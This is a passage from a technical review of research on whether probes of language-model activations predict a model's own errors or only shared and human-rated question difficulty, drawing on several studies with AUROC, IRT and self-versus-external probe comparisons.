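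The benefit extended to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model whose records were not in the general predictor's training data. The general predictor had an AUROC of 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

Part of this gain does not come from shared difficulty. The predictor saw the responses, so it could improve by getting better at checking answers, which helps no matter who wrote them. The general predictor also had eight times as many training examples as each of the predictors it was compared with. When the researchers trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the general predictor's lead in AUROC for Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

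Leaving out the response again gives a better test of shared difficulty. In that version, adding the other models' records to the training data raised the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B from 0.735 to 0.781. The general predictor had no answer to check, so it had most likely learned which questions language models tend to get wrong. It also had more training data, but the extra data consisted of other models' results, which would be of little use if each model had its own pattern of failure.

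Xiao and colleagues also trained a general predictor without the name of the model that had answered. Its input included the question and the chosen option, but not the full response, whose style might have revealed the model. Its AUROC was 0.847, compared with 0.852 when the name was included, although its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. The ranking of answers from likely right to likely wrong hardly depended on which model had given them.

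### How much a small text encoder can predict

Xiao and colleagues' outsiders are capable language models that store a lot of information about the subjects of the questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a far weaker one. Their outsider, sBERT, is a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that computes an embedding of the question. It can distinguish a question about sport from one about chemistry, but it is too small to store many answers.

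The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from this embedding whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. They call its score the approximate question-side effect (AQE). They trained a second network of the same design on LLaMA's own hidden states, then subtracted:

model-side contribution ≈ score from hidden states − score from sBERT

On ParaRel, a collection of factual prompts in 31 domains, the probe on LLaMA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.888 when training and test questions came from the same domains. sBERT alone reached 0.826. Chance is 0.5, so sBERT accounts for 0.326 of the probe's 0.388 above chance, or 84%. That leaves only 0.06 for anything specific to LLaMA's internal state.

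When the test questions came from new domains, the probe fell to 0.703 and sBERT to 0.576. The question-side share of the probe's performance above chance was only 37%, and the remainder doubled to 0.13. Seo and colleagues suggest that the probe uses more model-side information when question-side shortcuts are weaker. However, the training questions came from the same 15 domains in both tests, so the probe should not have changed. A simpler explanation is that question-side and model-side information predict many of the same failures, and subtracting sBERT's performance counts all of this overlap as question-side. In familiar domains, sBERT already predicts so much that little is left to count as model-side.

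The subtraction can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating what the probe gains from LLaMA's own state. sBERT is a weak baseline and may miss signs of difficulty in the question. If LLaMA's hidden states carry those signs, the subtraction counts them as information about the model. The remainder may therefore be either too high or too low.

Seo and colleagues describe several ways to predict from the question alone whether a model will be marked correct. Yes/no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Other questions have several correct answers but only one in the answer key. For example, the only answer listed in ParaRel for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit. If such questions are common in one domain, a probe can score well by predicting failure for the whole domain. The probe is then predicting a fault in the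 marking, which looks just like shared difficulty because it affects every solver.

Another of their examples, a model that is strong in science but weak in history, is not a case of shared difficulty. Suppose most other models have the opposite profile. An outsider trained on this model's record would learn to predict its failures on history questions without access to its activations. In the IRT formula, the outsider would be predicting a negative δ, not a large b.

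An outsider's success therefore shows only that the question and a record of the model's past results are enough to make the prediction. That record can reveal the model's particular weaknesses as well as general difficulty, so the success doesn't establish that probes read difficulty for anyone. Evidence for shared difficulty has to come from predictions that carry over from one model to another, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment with eight models.

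One of Seo and colleagues' results supports the view that some useful information comes from the model. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. This confidence score had an AUROC of 0.69 in ParaRel's familiar domains, well below the probe's 0.89. In the new domains it scored 0.73, slightly above the probe's 0.70. A single number can hold little detail about the question's topic, which may be why the score held up when the topics changed.

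### Errors that look like correct recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) approach the question by examining how a model recalls a fact. Earlier research on correct recall had identified three steps. Early layers build a representation of the subject, such as Barack Obama. In the middle layers, attention, which moves information between tokens, carries this representation to the last token. The upper layers then extract the answer.

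A model may follow the same steps to a wrong answer as to a right one. "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text. This association gives the right answer when the prompt asks where Obama studied, but it can also make a model answer "Chicago" when the prompt asks where he was born. A probe that detects recall will give both answers a high score.

To test this, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. It got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended heavily on the person. There were 1,406 associated errors. The other 7,381 were unassociated errors, in which the model produced a plausible name or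 date with little input from what it had stored about the person.

Associated errors resembled correct answers in other respects too. At layer 25, the last-token activations had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of about 0.2 among correct answers, 0.2 among associated errors, and 0.5 among unassociated errors. Some resemblance follows from the definition, because the researchers sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention from the name. But the resemblance also appeared when the researchers directly disturbed the representations of the name and the last token, which was not part of the sorting.

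They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error and compared the probes with two simpler predictors: the probability the model assigned to its answer and the average monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page.

| Predictor (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
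| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe did, although they contain no information about LLaMA. Among the least viewed people, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors. Associated errors, like correct answers, occur mostly with famous people, so fame cannot distinguish the two. The probe also lost most of its advantage over chance on associated errors. Because most errors in the dataset were unassociated, a probe could score well overall while doing poorly on mistakes about famous people.

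Training the model itself to recognise its errors gave a similar result. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training with associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

These results count against the idea that a model represents whether its answer is true, but they are weaker evidence that probes read how hard a question is for anyone. Whether a model has stored associations with a person is a fact about that model, even if fame predicts it well. A probe that detected these associations could still identify an obscure person for whom this model happens to have them. The AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors also has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the probe had some information that page views lacked. That information might have come from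 the model's own state or from the kind of fact requested.

### What equal performance leaves open

Research on other kinds of behaviour has found mixed results when comparing insiders with outsiders. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used a record of their past behaviour to predict how they would act, and their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. An outside model with the same record reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and the outsider matched the insider in both cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation by an outside model that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger. None of the three papers measured how well models predict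 their own correctness.

Even if the two predictors tied exactly, the model's activations could still contain information about its own coming failure. The tie would show that a predictor can reach the same average score without that information. Suppose a model is about to fail 20 of 100 questions. A predictor that reads its activations identifies ten of them, all about facts this model has not stored. An outside predictor identifies the other ten, all hard for most models. If neither raises any false alarms, their scores are the same, even though the first predictor's information is entirely specific to the model. Combining the two would reveal this, because together they would identify all 20 failures. Xiao and colleagues compared their predictors only separately.

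Agreement between models could also hide a self-probe's access to information that an outsider lacks. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the outsider is usually a language model too, and its activations may contain a signal of its own success. At the 80% agreement they found on factual questions, a probe that predicted the outsider's own success perfectly, and used no other information, would be right about the other model 80% of the time. A self-probe that predicted its model's coming failure with 80% accuracy would do no better. The tie would look like evidence that both probes were reading the difficulty of the question, even though each was reading the state of its own model. The disagreement subset is meant to remove the outsider's advantage.

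## Human difficulty ratings against the model's own success rate

Another language model is an imperfect measure of shared difficulty, because its activations may carry a signal of its own success. Students' exam results avoid this problem, since they measure how hard a problem is for people and can be compared with a model's results on the same problem. A probe that had learned only what people find hard could not predict the model's failures much better than the students' results do. This research relies heavily on mathematics contests, because the organisers publish how many entrants solved each problem.

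### Difficulty for students and difficulty for models

Ding and colleagues put the difficulty scores in Easy2Hard-Bench on a scale from 0 to 1. The AMC dataset has about 4,000 problems from six contests, which range from the AMC 8, for younger pupils, to HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The shares of students who solved each problem are not directly comparable, because stronger students enter the harder contests, but IRT can allow for this. Ding and colleagues used a version that also allows for guessing on multiple-choice questions:

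P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · sigmoid(θ − b)

Here c is the chance of guessing the answer correctly. With five options, c would be about 0.2, and a student whose ability equals the problem's difficulty would have a 60% chance of solving it. On the resulting scale, a question about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.13, and one about the number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table is rated 0.78.

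The scores for problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, also come from people. Ding and colleagues used a rating system like those in chess and treated each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem. For GSM8K, they instead fitted IRT to language models' results from a public leaderboard.

The AMC and Codeforces scores therefore estimate b for people, while the GSM8K scores estimate b for language models. None of them measures any particular model's success rate.

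### Sixty models and three datasets

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested whether activations contain these scores. They trained linear probes on 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 500 problems from each of the two mathematical datasets. For every layer and every token position after the question, they fitted a probe to 80% of the problems, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this until each problem had been tested on once.

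The best probes had Spearman correlations with difficulty of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell chose the best layer and position using the same scores they report, which slightly inflates the figures but cannot explain the 0.3 gap between AMC and GSM8K. They conclude that models represent what people find hard much better than what other models find hard.

Probes predicted the human difficulty of AMC problems nearly as well from small models as from large ones. The lowest correlation for any model was 0.82, from a Qwen programming model with half a billion parameters. A model of that size presumably fails most of these problems, so a model can represent how hard students find contest problems without being able to solve them. A good probe for human difficulty is therefore not evidence that a model can anticipate its own failures.

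To measure the effect of size, the researchers fitted a power law to the gap between each model's correlation ρ and a perfect score:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore have a gap about 14% smaller on Codeforces, 10% smaller on AMC and 5% smaller on GSM8K. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC but only 12% on GSM8K. The relationship is clearer for human difficulty, but in neither case does size make much difference.

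A more serious weakness of the comparison between AMC and GSM8K is that the datasets differ in more than the source of their labels. The AMC set combines contests of very different levels, while GSM8K consists of one kind of word problem with a narrower range of difficulty. A wide range makes ranking easier, because a probe that could only tell AMC 8 problems from tournament problems would already put many pairs in the right order. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that scores based on models' attempts are noisier, which may also contribute, although thousands of models went into the GSM8K scores. Because the two datasets contain different problems, the results cannot separate these explanations from a real difference in what models represent.

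### The two probes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked both kinds of difficulty as a model improved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct final answers. They saved the model after every step and fitted new probes to each version. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%.

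The AMC probes remained stable or improved during training, but the GSM8K probes' correlations fell by up to half in the early and middle layers. After the researchers removed the steady trend over training from both the probe scores and the model's accuracy, saved versions of the model with better AMC probes still tended to have higher accuracy, while those with better GSM8K probes tended to have slightly lower accuracy (p = 0.022). They infer that reinforcement learning strengthens the representation of human difficulty and overwrites that of model-based difficulty.

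A single training run is weak evidence for this, and the p-value probably overstates it because successive versions of a model are not independent observations. The result is also of little use for judging whether the model was losing track of its own failures. The GSM8K scores measure what was hard for the models on a leaderboard from 2023 and 2024, and those models' difficulties may simply have become less relevant to Qwen as it improved.

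### Steering towards "easy"

If the probe's direction represents difficulty, moving the activations along it might change how the model solves problems. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this by adding multiples of the AMC probe's weights, from −3 to +3, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved MATH500 problems. Negative multiples, which pushed the activations towards "easy", raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems, with the largest gains at −3. They also made the model's answers shorter and increased the amount of Python code in them. Pushing towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

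Steering along the direction evidently affects the model's output, but perhaps not by making the model represent the problem as easier. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote some code and gave the right answer. Part of the gain may come from breaking such loops, and other changes to the activations might break them too. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions of the same size. They tested only one model and acknowledge that the effect may be specific to it.

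### Two labels on the same problems

The later study by Lugoloobi and colleagues avoids confounding from dataset differences by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. One set of probes predicted the difficulty score based on students' results, and another predicted the model's own success rate. The researchers trained each on 640 problems and tested it on 2,975 others. They compared the probes with a linear model given only the problem's words, with rarer words weighted more heavily (TF-IDF). The table gives Spearman correlations. For GPT-OSS-20B, "low", "medium" and "high" are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

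| Predicted quantity | Input | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Words only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate | Activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate | Words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

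Probes predicted human difficulty ratings more accurately than the model's own success rate in every case. The problems and activations were the same for both, so a difference between datasets cannot explain the gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models robustly represent what people find hard and that the signal of their own success is more fragile.

Words alone predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, which suggests that the topic and the style of the contest already give a good idea of how students will do. The activations improved on the words by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success rate. The model's own success was harder to predict, but the activations added at least as much to that prediction. However, equal differences in correlation do not always represent equal amounts of information, and a model that only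 weighs words captures mathematical content poorly.

English vocabulary does not explain the result for human difficulty. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on four models, using the AMC problems in English and 20 other languages. On new problems in the language they were trained on, the probes had an average correlation with human difficulty of 0.79 to 0.86, depending on the model. On problems in a different language, the average was 0.75 to 0.79. The probes may rely on the topic and the formulas, which translation preserves, but simple features such as length and symbol density had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.32. All the labels come from students, so the study does not test whether models represent their own success.

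### The best score a perfect probe could get

Noise in the labels limits the score of even a perfect probe, so a low correlation with success rates does not necessarily mean that the activations contain little information about success.

Suppose a model's true success rate s varies from problem to problem. With K attempts per problem, the variance of the estimated rate ŝ is

Var(ŝ) = Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)]/K

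where E is the average over problems. The first term is real variation between problems, and the second is noise. Take an invented model whose success rates have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then Var(s) is 0.0225, and E[s(1 − s)] is 0.9 − 0.9² − 0.0225 = 0.0675. With five attempts, the noise term is 0.0675/5 = 0.0135. A perfect probe outputs s exactly, and its correlation with the labels would be

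√(0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0135)) = 0.79

With fifty attempts, the noise term shrinks to 0.00135, and the limit rises to 0.97. An imperfect probe's correlation is multiplied by the same limit. If its correlation with the true rates is 0.5, its expected correlation with five-attempt labels is about 0.5 × 0.79, or 0.40.

These limits apply to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Ties also limit Spearman correlations. If a model solved 80% of the problems on all five attempts, those problems would share a single rank, and a probe that gave every problem a different score could reach a Spearman correlation of at most about 0.70.

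Lugoloobi and colleagues made only five attempts per problem with GPT-OSS-20B, so noise could explain part of its low correlations and part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40. As the model reasoned for longer, the share of AMC problems on which its most frequent answer was correct rose from 60% to 84%, which probably left less variation between problems to predict. Suppose the success rates had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.35 at the low setting, which limits the correlation to 0.92, and the values of the earlier example at the high setting. The correlation for a probe that was equally good at both settings would then fall from 0.58 to 0.50. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers do not report how much the success rates varied.

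The words-only results are consistent with this explanation. The words-only correlation with success fell by 0.17 between the low and high settings, almost exactly as much as the probe's. If the activations had lost information about success while the labels remained equally predictable, there would be no reason for the words-only correlation to fall too.

Noise cannot explain the results for the Qwen models, which made fifty attempts at each problem. Even if noise capped the correlation at 0.97, as in the example, correcting for it would raise a correlation of 0.64 only to 0.66, far below the 0.85 to 0.87 for human difficulty. For these models, a linear probe recovers human difficulty better than it recovers the model's own success rate. This might be because success depends on details of the solution that are hard to predict from the question, or because 640 examples are too few to learn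 each model's particular pattern of failures.

### Problems that sampling marks as unsolvable

Noise matters most for problems with an estimated success rate of zero. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a problem has a 59% chance of failing all of five attempts, but only a 0.5% chance of failing all of fifty. A label of zero from five attempts therefore covers both problems the model cannot solve and problems it solves occasionally.

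Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined such problems more closely in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They had four open-weight models answer 1,000 problems from GSM8K and 1,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and sampled six answers per problem. The models failed all six attempts on 5% to 8% of the GSM8K problems and 29% to 44% of the MATH problems.

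The researchers then made six further attempts in which the model always chose the most likely next token. One attempt used the unmodified model, and each of the other five replaced one activation vector at the end of the prompt with a substitute, such as zeros, random numbers or a scrambled version of the original. For 10% to 23% of the problems that the model had failed six times, at least one of these new attempts was correct.

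This shows that six failures do not mean a model cannot solve a problem, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the unaltered model would solve all of these problems in normal use. When it made a single attempt, always choosing the most likely token, it solved at most 6% of them. It is also unclear whether altering the activations helps much more than trying again. Replacing one ordinary attempt with an altered one raised the total number of solved problems by fewer than two per 1,000 on average, in a comparison that also included a multiple-choice benchmark.

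Some of a correctness probe's apparent errors may therefore be correct predictions. A probe that gives a problem a 15% chance of success is penalized if the label is zero, although 15% may be right. More attempts would correct this, but the label would still depend on sampling settings. When Zhou and colleagues made one model's sampling less random, the share of GSM8K problems that it failed on all four attempts rose from 6.7% to 8.2%. A probe trained under one set of sampling settings may thus be slightly wrong under another.

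In the experiment, replacing an activation with zeros or random numbers turned some failures into successes, even though those vectors have nothing to do with difficulty. So without a comparison with random directions, it's hard to know how much of the effect of steering towards "easy" depends on what the direction represents.

### Predicting failures better than the ratings do

Although the probes recovered human difficulty more accurately, a probe trained on the model's own outcomes predicted failure better than human difficulty did. Lugoloobi and colleagues took five answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each AMC problem and marked the problem as a failure if the most frequent answer was wrong. The probe outperformed the students' difficulty scores at all three reasoning settings, and its AUROC was 0.79 at low, 0.74 at medium and 0.69 at high.

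This is good evidence that the probe does not just recover human difficulty. A probe that did would be an imperfect copy of the difficulty scores and should predict failures less well than the scores do. The scores contain errors too, so a probe could in theory beat them by estimating human difficulty more accurately, but the errors appear to be small. Ding and colleagues give uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.09 for four example problems from the dataset, compared with a standard deviation of 0.24 across all the problems.

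The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty ratings also fell as the model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high setting. If the probe were tied to human difficulty, the correlation would not have fallen in this way. The drop makes sense if longer reasoning let the model solve many problems that students find hard, so that its remaining failures had less to do with human difficulty.

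However, the probe had the advantage of learning from this model's successes and failures, whereas the difficulty scores came from students alone. A classifier that sees only the text can learn from the same outcomes, so it too might do better than the human scores, even without access to activations. On the AMC problems, this text-only classifier had AUROCs of 0.69, 0.65 and 0.63 at the three settings, and the probe's were 0.07 to 0.10 higher. That gap is a better indication of what the activations contributed than the probe's lead over the human scores, though a stronger text classifier might have narrowed it.

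The answer format also differs, since students in the AMC contests chose from a list of options, while models on the benchmark must produce the answer themselves. Ding and colleagues removed problems that make no sense without their options, and their formula allows for guessing, but students can also use the options to rule out answers or work backwards. The format could therefore make a problem harder for the model than for students. A probe that picked out such problems would predict the model's success better than the human scores do, without detecting anything peculiar to this model.

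The decline in AUROC with longer reasoning is less general than the study's main figures suggest. Averaged over three other mathematics datasets, the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.64, which the researchers take as a sign that longer reasoning makes success harder to read. But on MATH, with 5,000 test problems, it was about 0.85 at all three reasoning settings. Much of the fall in the average comes from the 2025 AIME, an invitational contest with only 30 problems. At the high setting, the model failed just two of them, too few for a meaningful AUROC. The decline on AMC is more reliable because that test set has nearly 3,000 problems.

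### Longer reasoning on problems that people find hard

Lugoloobi and colleagues propose an explanation for the growing gap between human difficulty and the model's own. They compared how many tokens GPT-OSS-20B wrote on each AMC problem with how difficult the problem was for students. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, and this relationship strengthened at higher reasoning settings. They report that this held even for problems well within the model's ability. They conclude that the length of the model's reasoning reflects human difficulty more than the model's chance of failure.

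The data do not fully separate difficulty for students from difficulty for the model. Longer answers also went with lower actual and predicted success, and this relationship, too, became stronger at higher settings. Length therefore tracked both kinds of difficulty. Finding out which one matters would require comparing problems that the model solves equally often but students do not, and then doing the reverse.

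If length does follow human difficulty, it may be because problems that students find hard often need more steps, which a model has to write out even when it can solve them. A long but reliable calculation would produce this pattern even if the model didn't represent what students find hard. Length would then be a poor signal of coming failure for a capable model.

### Difficulty that models share and people do not

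A probe that predicts failures better than human ratings do must be using something other than human difficulty, but it may still be using difficulty that language models share, as in the earlier example of counting. The less the two kinds of difficulty agree, the more a probe could outperform human ratings in this way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement in *RIDE*, which aims to make mathematics problems harder for language models. They had 35 models answer 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a dataset of difficult mathematics questions, and fitted IRT to the results. The Spearman correlation between the fitted difficulty and the dataset's human-style ratings was only 0.34, so the ratings account for about 12% of the variation in difficulty ranks. When they fitted difficulty to the 11 Qwen models alone, the correlation was 0.28.

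The low figure is not just a sign that the fitted difficulties are arbitrary, because they help predict the models' answers. Li and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and predicted them from the fitted abilities and difficulties. The AUROC was about 0.90, even without the simulated solvers added in their final version. Part of this score comes from the large differences in ability between the models, which answered between 13% and 95% of the problems correctly. Still, the prediction used no term for a particular model's strengths and weaknesses. The order of the problems also hardly changed when the researchers added five more models, although five is a small addition to 35.

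The relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for models may nonetheless be stronger than the correlation of 0.34 suggests. Unlike the AMC scores, the DeepMath ratings are not based on students' results. They follow a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for mathematics contests, and language models can assign ratings on that scale. The dataset also consists mainly of hard problems, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to lower a correlation. People and models may agree more on easier material. Ding and colleagues asked 50 people to judge which problem in a pair was harder, and the majority's choices matched the model-based difficulty better on GSM8K than on the other two datasets checked this way. But these judgments don't show which problems people could solve.

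The AMC results therefore fit two accounts of what the probe detects. GPT-OSS-20B may have its own pattern of failures, which its activations partly encode. Or it may fail on the same problems as most language models with similar training, in which case the activations encode only that a problem is of this kind. The growing divergence from human difficulty doesn't favour either account, since other models' results would probably also diverge from students' as the models reasoned for longer. Either kind of signal could help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, as long as that model doesn't have the same weaknesses.

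Lugoloobi and colleagues already have some of the data needed to choose between these accounts: answers to the same AMC problems from GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models. They could check whether the Qwen models' success rates predict GPT-OSS-20B's failures, and whether its probe still improves on a baseline that includes those rates. Two related models would give only a rough measure of shared difficulty, but unlike the students' scores, it would reflect difficulties that language models have in common.

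## Whether another model's activations predict the failure as well

Another model's activations should predict GPT-OSS-20B's failures if it fails the same problems as most language models, but perhaps only its own activations will if it has its own pattern of failures. Researchers can test this by training a probe on one model's activations to predict a different model's results. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) proposed a similar method for cases where a model's activations are unavailable. An open model processes the question and the answer, and a classifier uses the open model's activations to estimate how far to trust the answer.

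Kadavath and colleagues had already run a similar comparison with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but were trained on different text. They fine-tuned each model to predict which trivia questions A could answer and, separately, which ones B could answer. In predicting A's correctness, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's, B reached 0.872 and A 0.846, so only B predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

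### Public and private information

Ashuach and colleagues ran a much larger test, using probes that leave the models unchanged. They describe the hidden state *h* that a model computes for a question as having two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The symbol ⊕ means that the vector carries both a public and a private part. The public part consists of features that any model could represent after processing the question, such as its subject or the type of entity it asks about. The private part reflects the state of this particular model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. The formula is a hypothesis, and the researchers infer the private part by comparing probes rather than separating it from the public part.

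The self-probe and the external probe both learn from the right and wrong answers of the target, the model whose correctness is being predicted. An external probe on Llama's activations may thus learn to predict when Qwen will fail. The "premium gap" is the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe. If the target's activations held no private information about correctness, the best predictor would be whichever model represented the question best, regardless of which model was the target. A self-probe that beats every external probe suggests that the target's activations contain information about correctness that the other models' activations lack.

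The three main targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each also served as an outsider for the other two. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into vectors and does not answer questions, served only as an outsider. Another experiment added the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and an outsider.

Three of the datasets, TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA, test factual recall. HotpotQA normally comes with supporting documents, but the researchers withheld them so that the models had to answer from memory. The other two, MATH and GSM1K, test mathematics; GSM1K is a set of about 1,000 school-level word problems. The models always chose the most likely next token, with a limit of 32 tokens for a factual answer and 2,048 for a mathematical solution. The researchers used cross-validation so that no probe was scored on a question it had been trained on.

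### From all questions to disagreements

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on the factual datasets, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so its lead could just mean that Gemma represents questions better. For Llama and Qwen2.5, the best external probe did about as well as the self-probe or slightly better. On mathematics, no model's self-probe had an advantage. These results resemble the near-ties Xiao and colleagues found with fine-tuned predictors.

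The models agreed on 75% to 80% of questions, so such ties could occur even if a model's activations held private information. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes on only the questions where the models disagreed. Depending on the pair of models, these were 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions and 2,519 to 2,967 of the 10,000 MATH problems, but only 142 to 216 of the GSM1K problems.

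The probes were not retrained on these questions because the target is right on them exactly when the other model is wrong. An external probe trained on them could learn to detect the other model's success and then reverse the prediction. It would appear to predict the target while using only the other model's private information.

The IRT notation shows why the subset is useful. Let T be the target and E the external model. If their results are otherwise independent, the probability that T is the one that got a disputed question right is

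P(T right | exactly one right) = sigmoid(θ(T) − θ(E) + δ(T,q) − δ(E,q))

The shared difficulty b(q) appears in both models' chances of success, so it cancels when the two are compared. The target is no more likely to outperform the other model on hard questions than on easy ones, so a probe that had learned only shared difficulty should score about 0.5.

### The size of the factual advantage

On factual disagreements, self-probes did better than external probes. In the main experiment, the advantage was statistically significant for all nine combinations of target and factual dataset, with both linear probes and small neural networks. The table shows the linear results after Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen-3-32B, which made the external baseline stronger. Each cell gives the gap in AUROC averaged over layers, then the gap at the best layer.

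| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 / +0.056 | +0.034 / +0.081 | +0.025 / +0.035 | −0.010 / +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 / +0.065 | +0.018 / +0.030 | +0.020 / +0.042 | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 / +0.033 | +0.015 / +0.039 | +0.015 / +0.031 | −0.004 / +0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 / +0.005 | +0.022 / +0.012 | +0.015 / +0.045 | −0.009 / +0.001 |

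Nine of the twelve layer-averaged gaps on factual tasks were significant. The other three were the Mintaka results for all models but Llama. The tests may somewhat overstate significance, because they treat the ten cross-validation folds as independent although the folds share most of their training data. But the self-probe was compared with the best of several probes on other models' activations, which puts it at a disadvantage.

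The paper's headline figure for the factual advantage, about 5%, is easy to misread. It is not a gain of five points in AUROC or accuracy. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

(self − external) / (1 − external)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 and the share of 6.8% together imply that the best external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. On all TriviaQA questions, the same calculation gives about 0.73 and 0.75. Gemma's self-probe therefore lost most of its usefulness on the disagreements.

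Even at the best layers, the self-probes of the three smaller models scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on factual disagreements. These probes are therefore little help in choosing between two models when exactly one of them is right.

The factual advantage also depended on depth. It was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memory retrieval. That fits the account of recall that Cheang and colleagues tested, in which information about the subject moves to the last token in the middle layers.

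On MATH, the gap stayed around zero at every depth, but on GSM1K it was mostly negative. At the best layer, the external probe led by 0.145 for Gemma, 0.090 for Llama and 0.096 for Qwen2.5, while Qwen-3-32B's self-probe led by 0.015. The exact sizes are unreliable because an AUROC near chance has a standard error of at least 0.04 with 142 to 216 questions, and picking the best external probe from several inflates its score. Still, the three smaller models show no sign of a self-probe advantage.

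### A private signal that points the wrong way

Removing shared difficulty creates another problem. In the formula for disputed questions, the δ of the external model, E, has a minus sign, so anything that makes E more likely to succeed makes it less likely that the target, T, was the one that got the question right. If the external probe partly relies on signs that E will succeed, those signs will mislead it on these questions. A gap could then appear because E has private information, even if T has none.

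For example, suppose there are 100 easy questions, which each model gets right 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each gets right 20% of the time. Within each group, the models' results are independent.

| Questions | Both right | Only target right | Only external model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 hard | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Suppose the target's activations show only whether a question is easy or hard, and so contain no information specific to the target. Suppose also that the external model's activations show only whether that model will succeed. Over all 200 questions, the external model's success predicts the target's reasonably well, because both succeed more often on easy questions. The external probe learns to use this correlation and has an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.80 for the self-probe.

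Of the 64 disputed questions, half are easy and half are hard, and the target is right on half of each. The self-probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5. The external probe gives its higher score to every question the external model gets right. The target gets all of those questions wrong, so the external probe's AUROC is 0. The gap of 0.5 looks like overwhelming evidence that the target has private knowledge, even though it has none.

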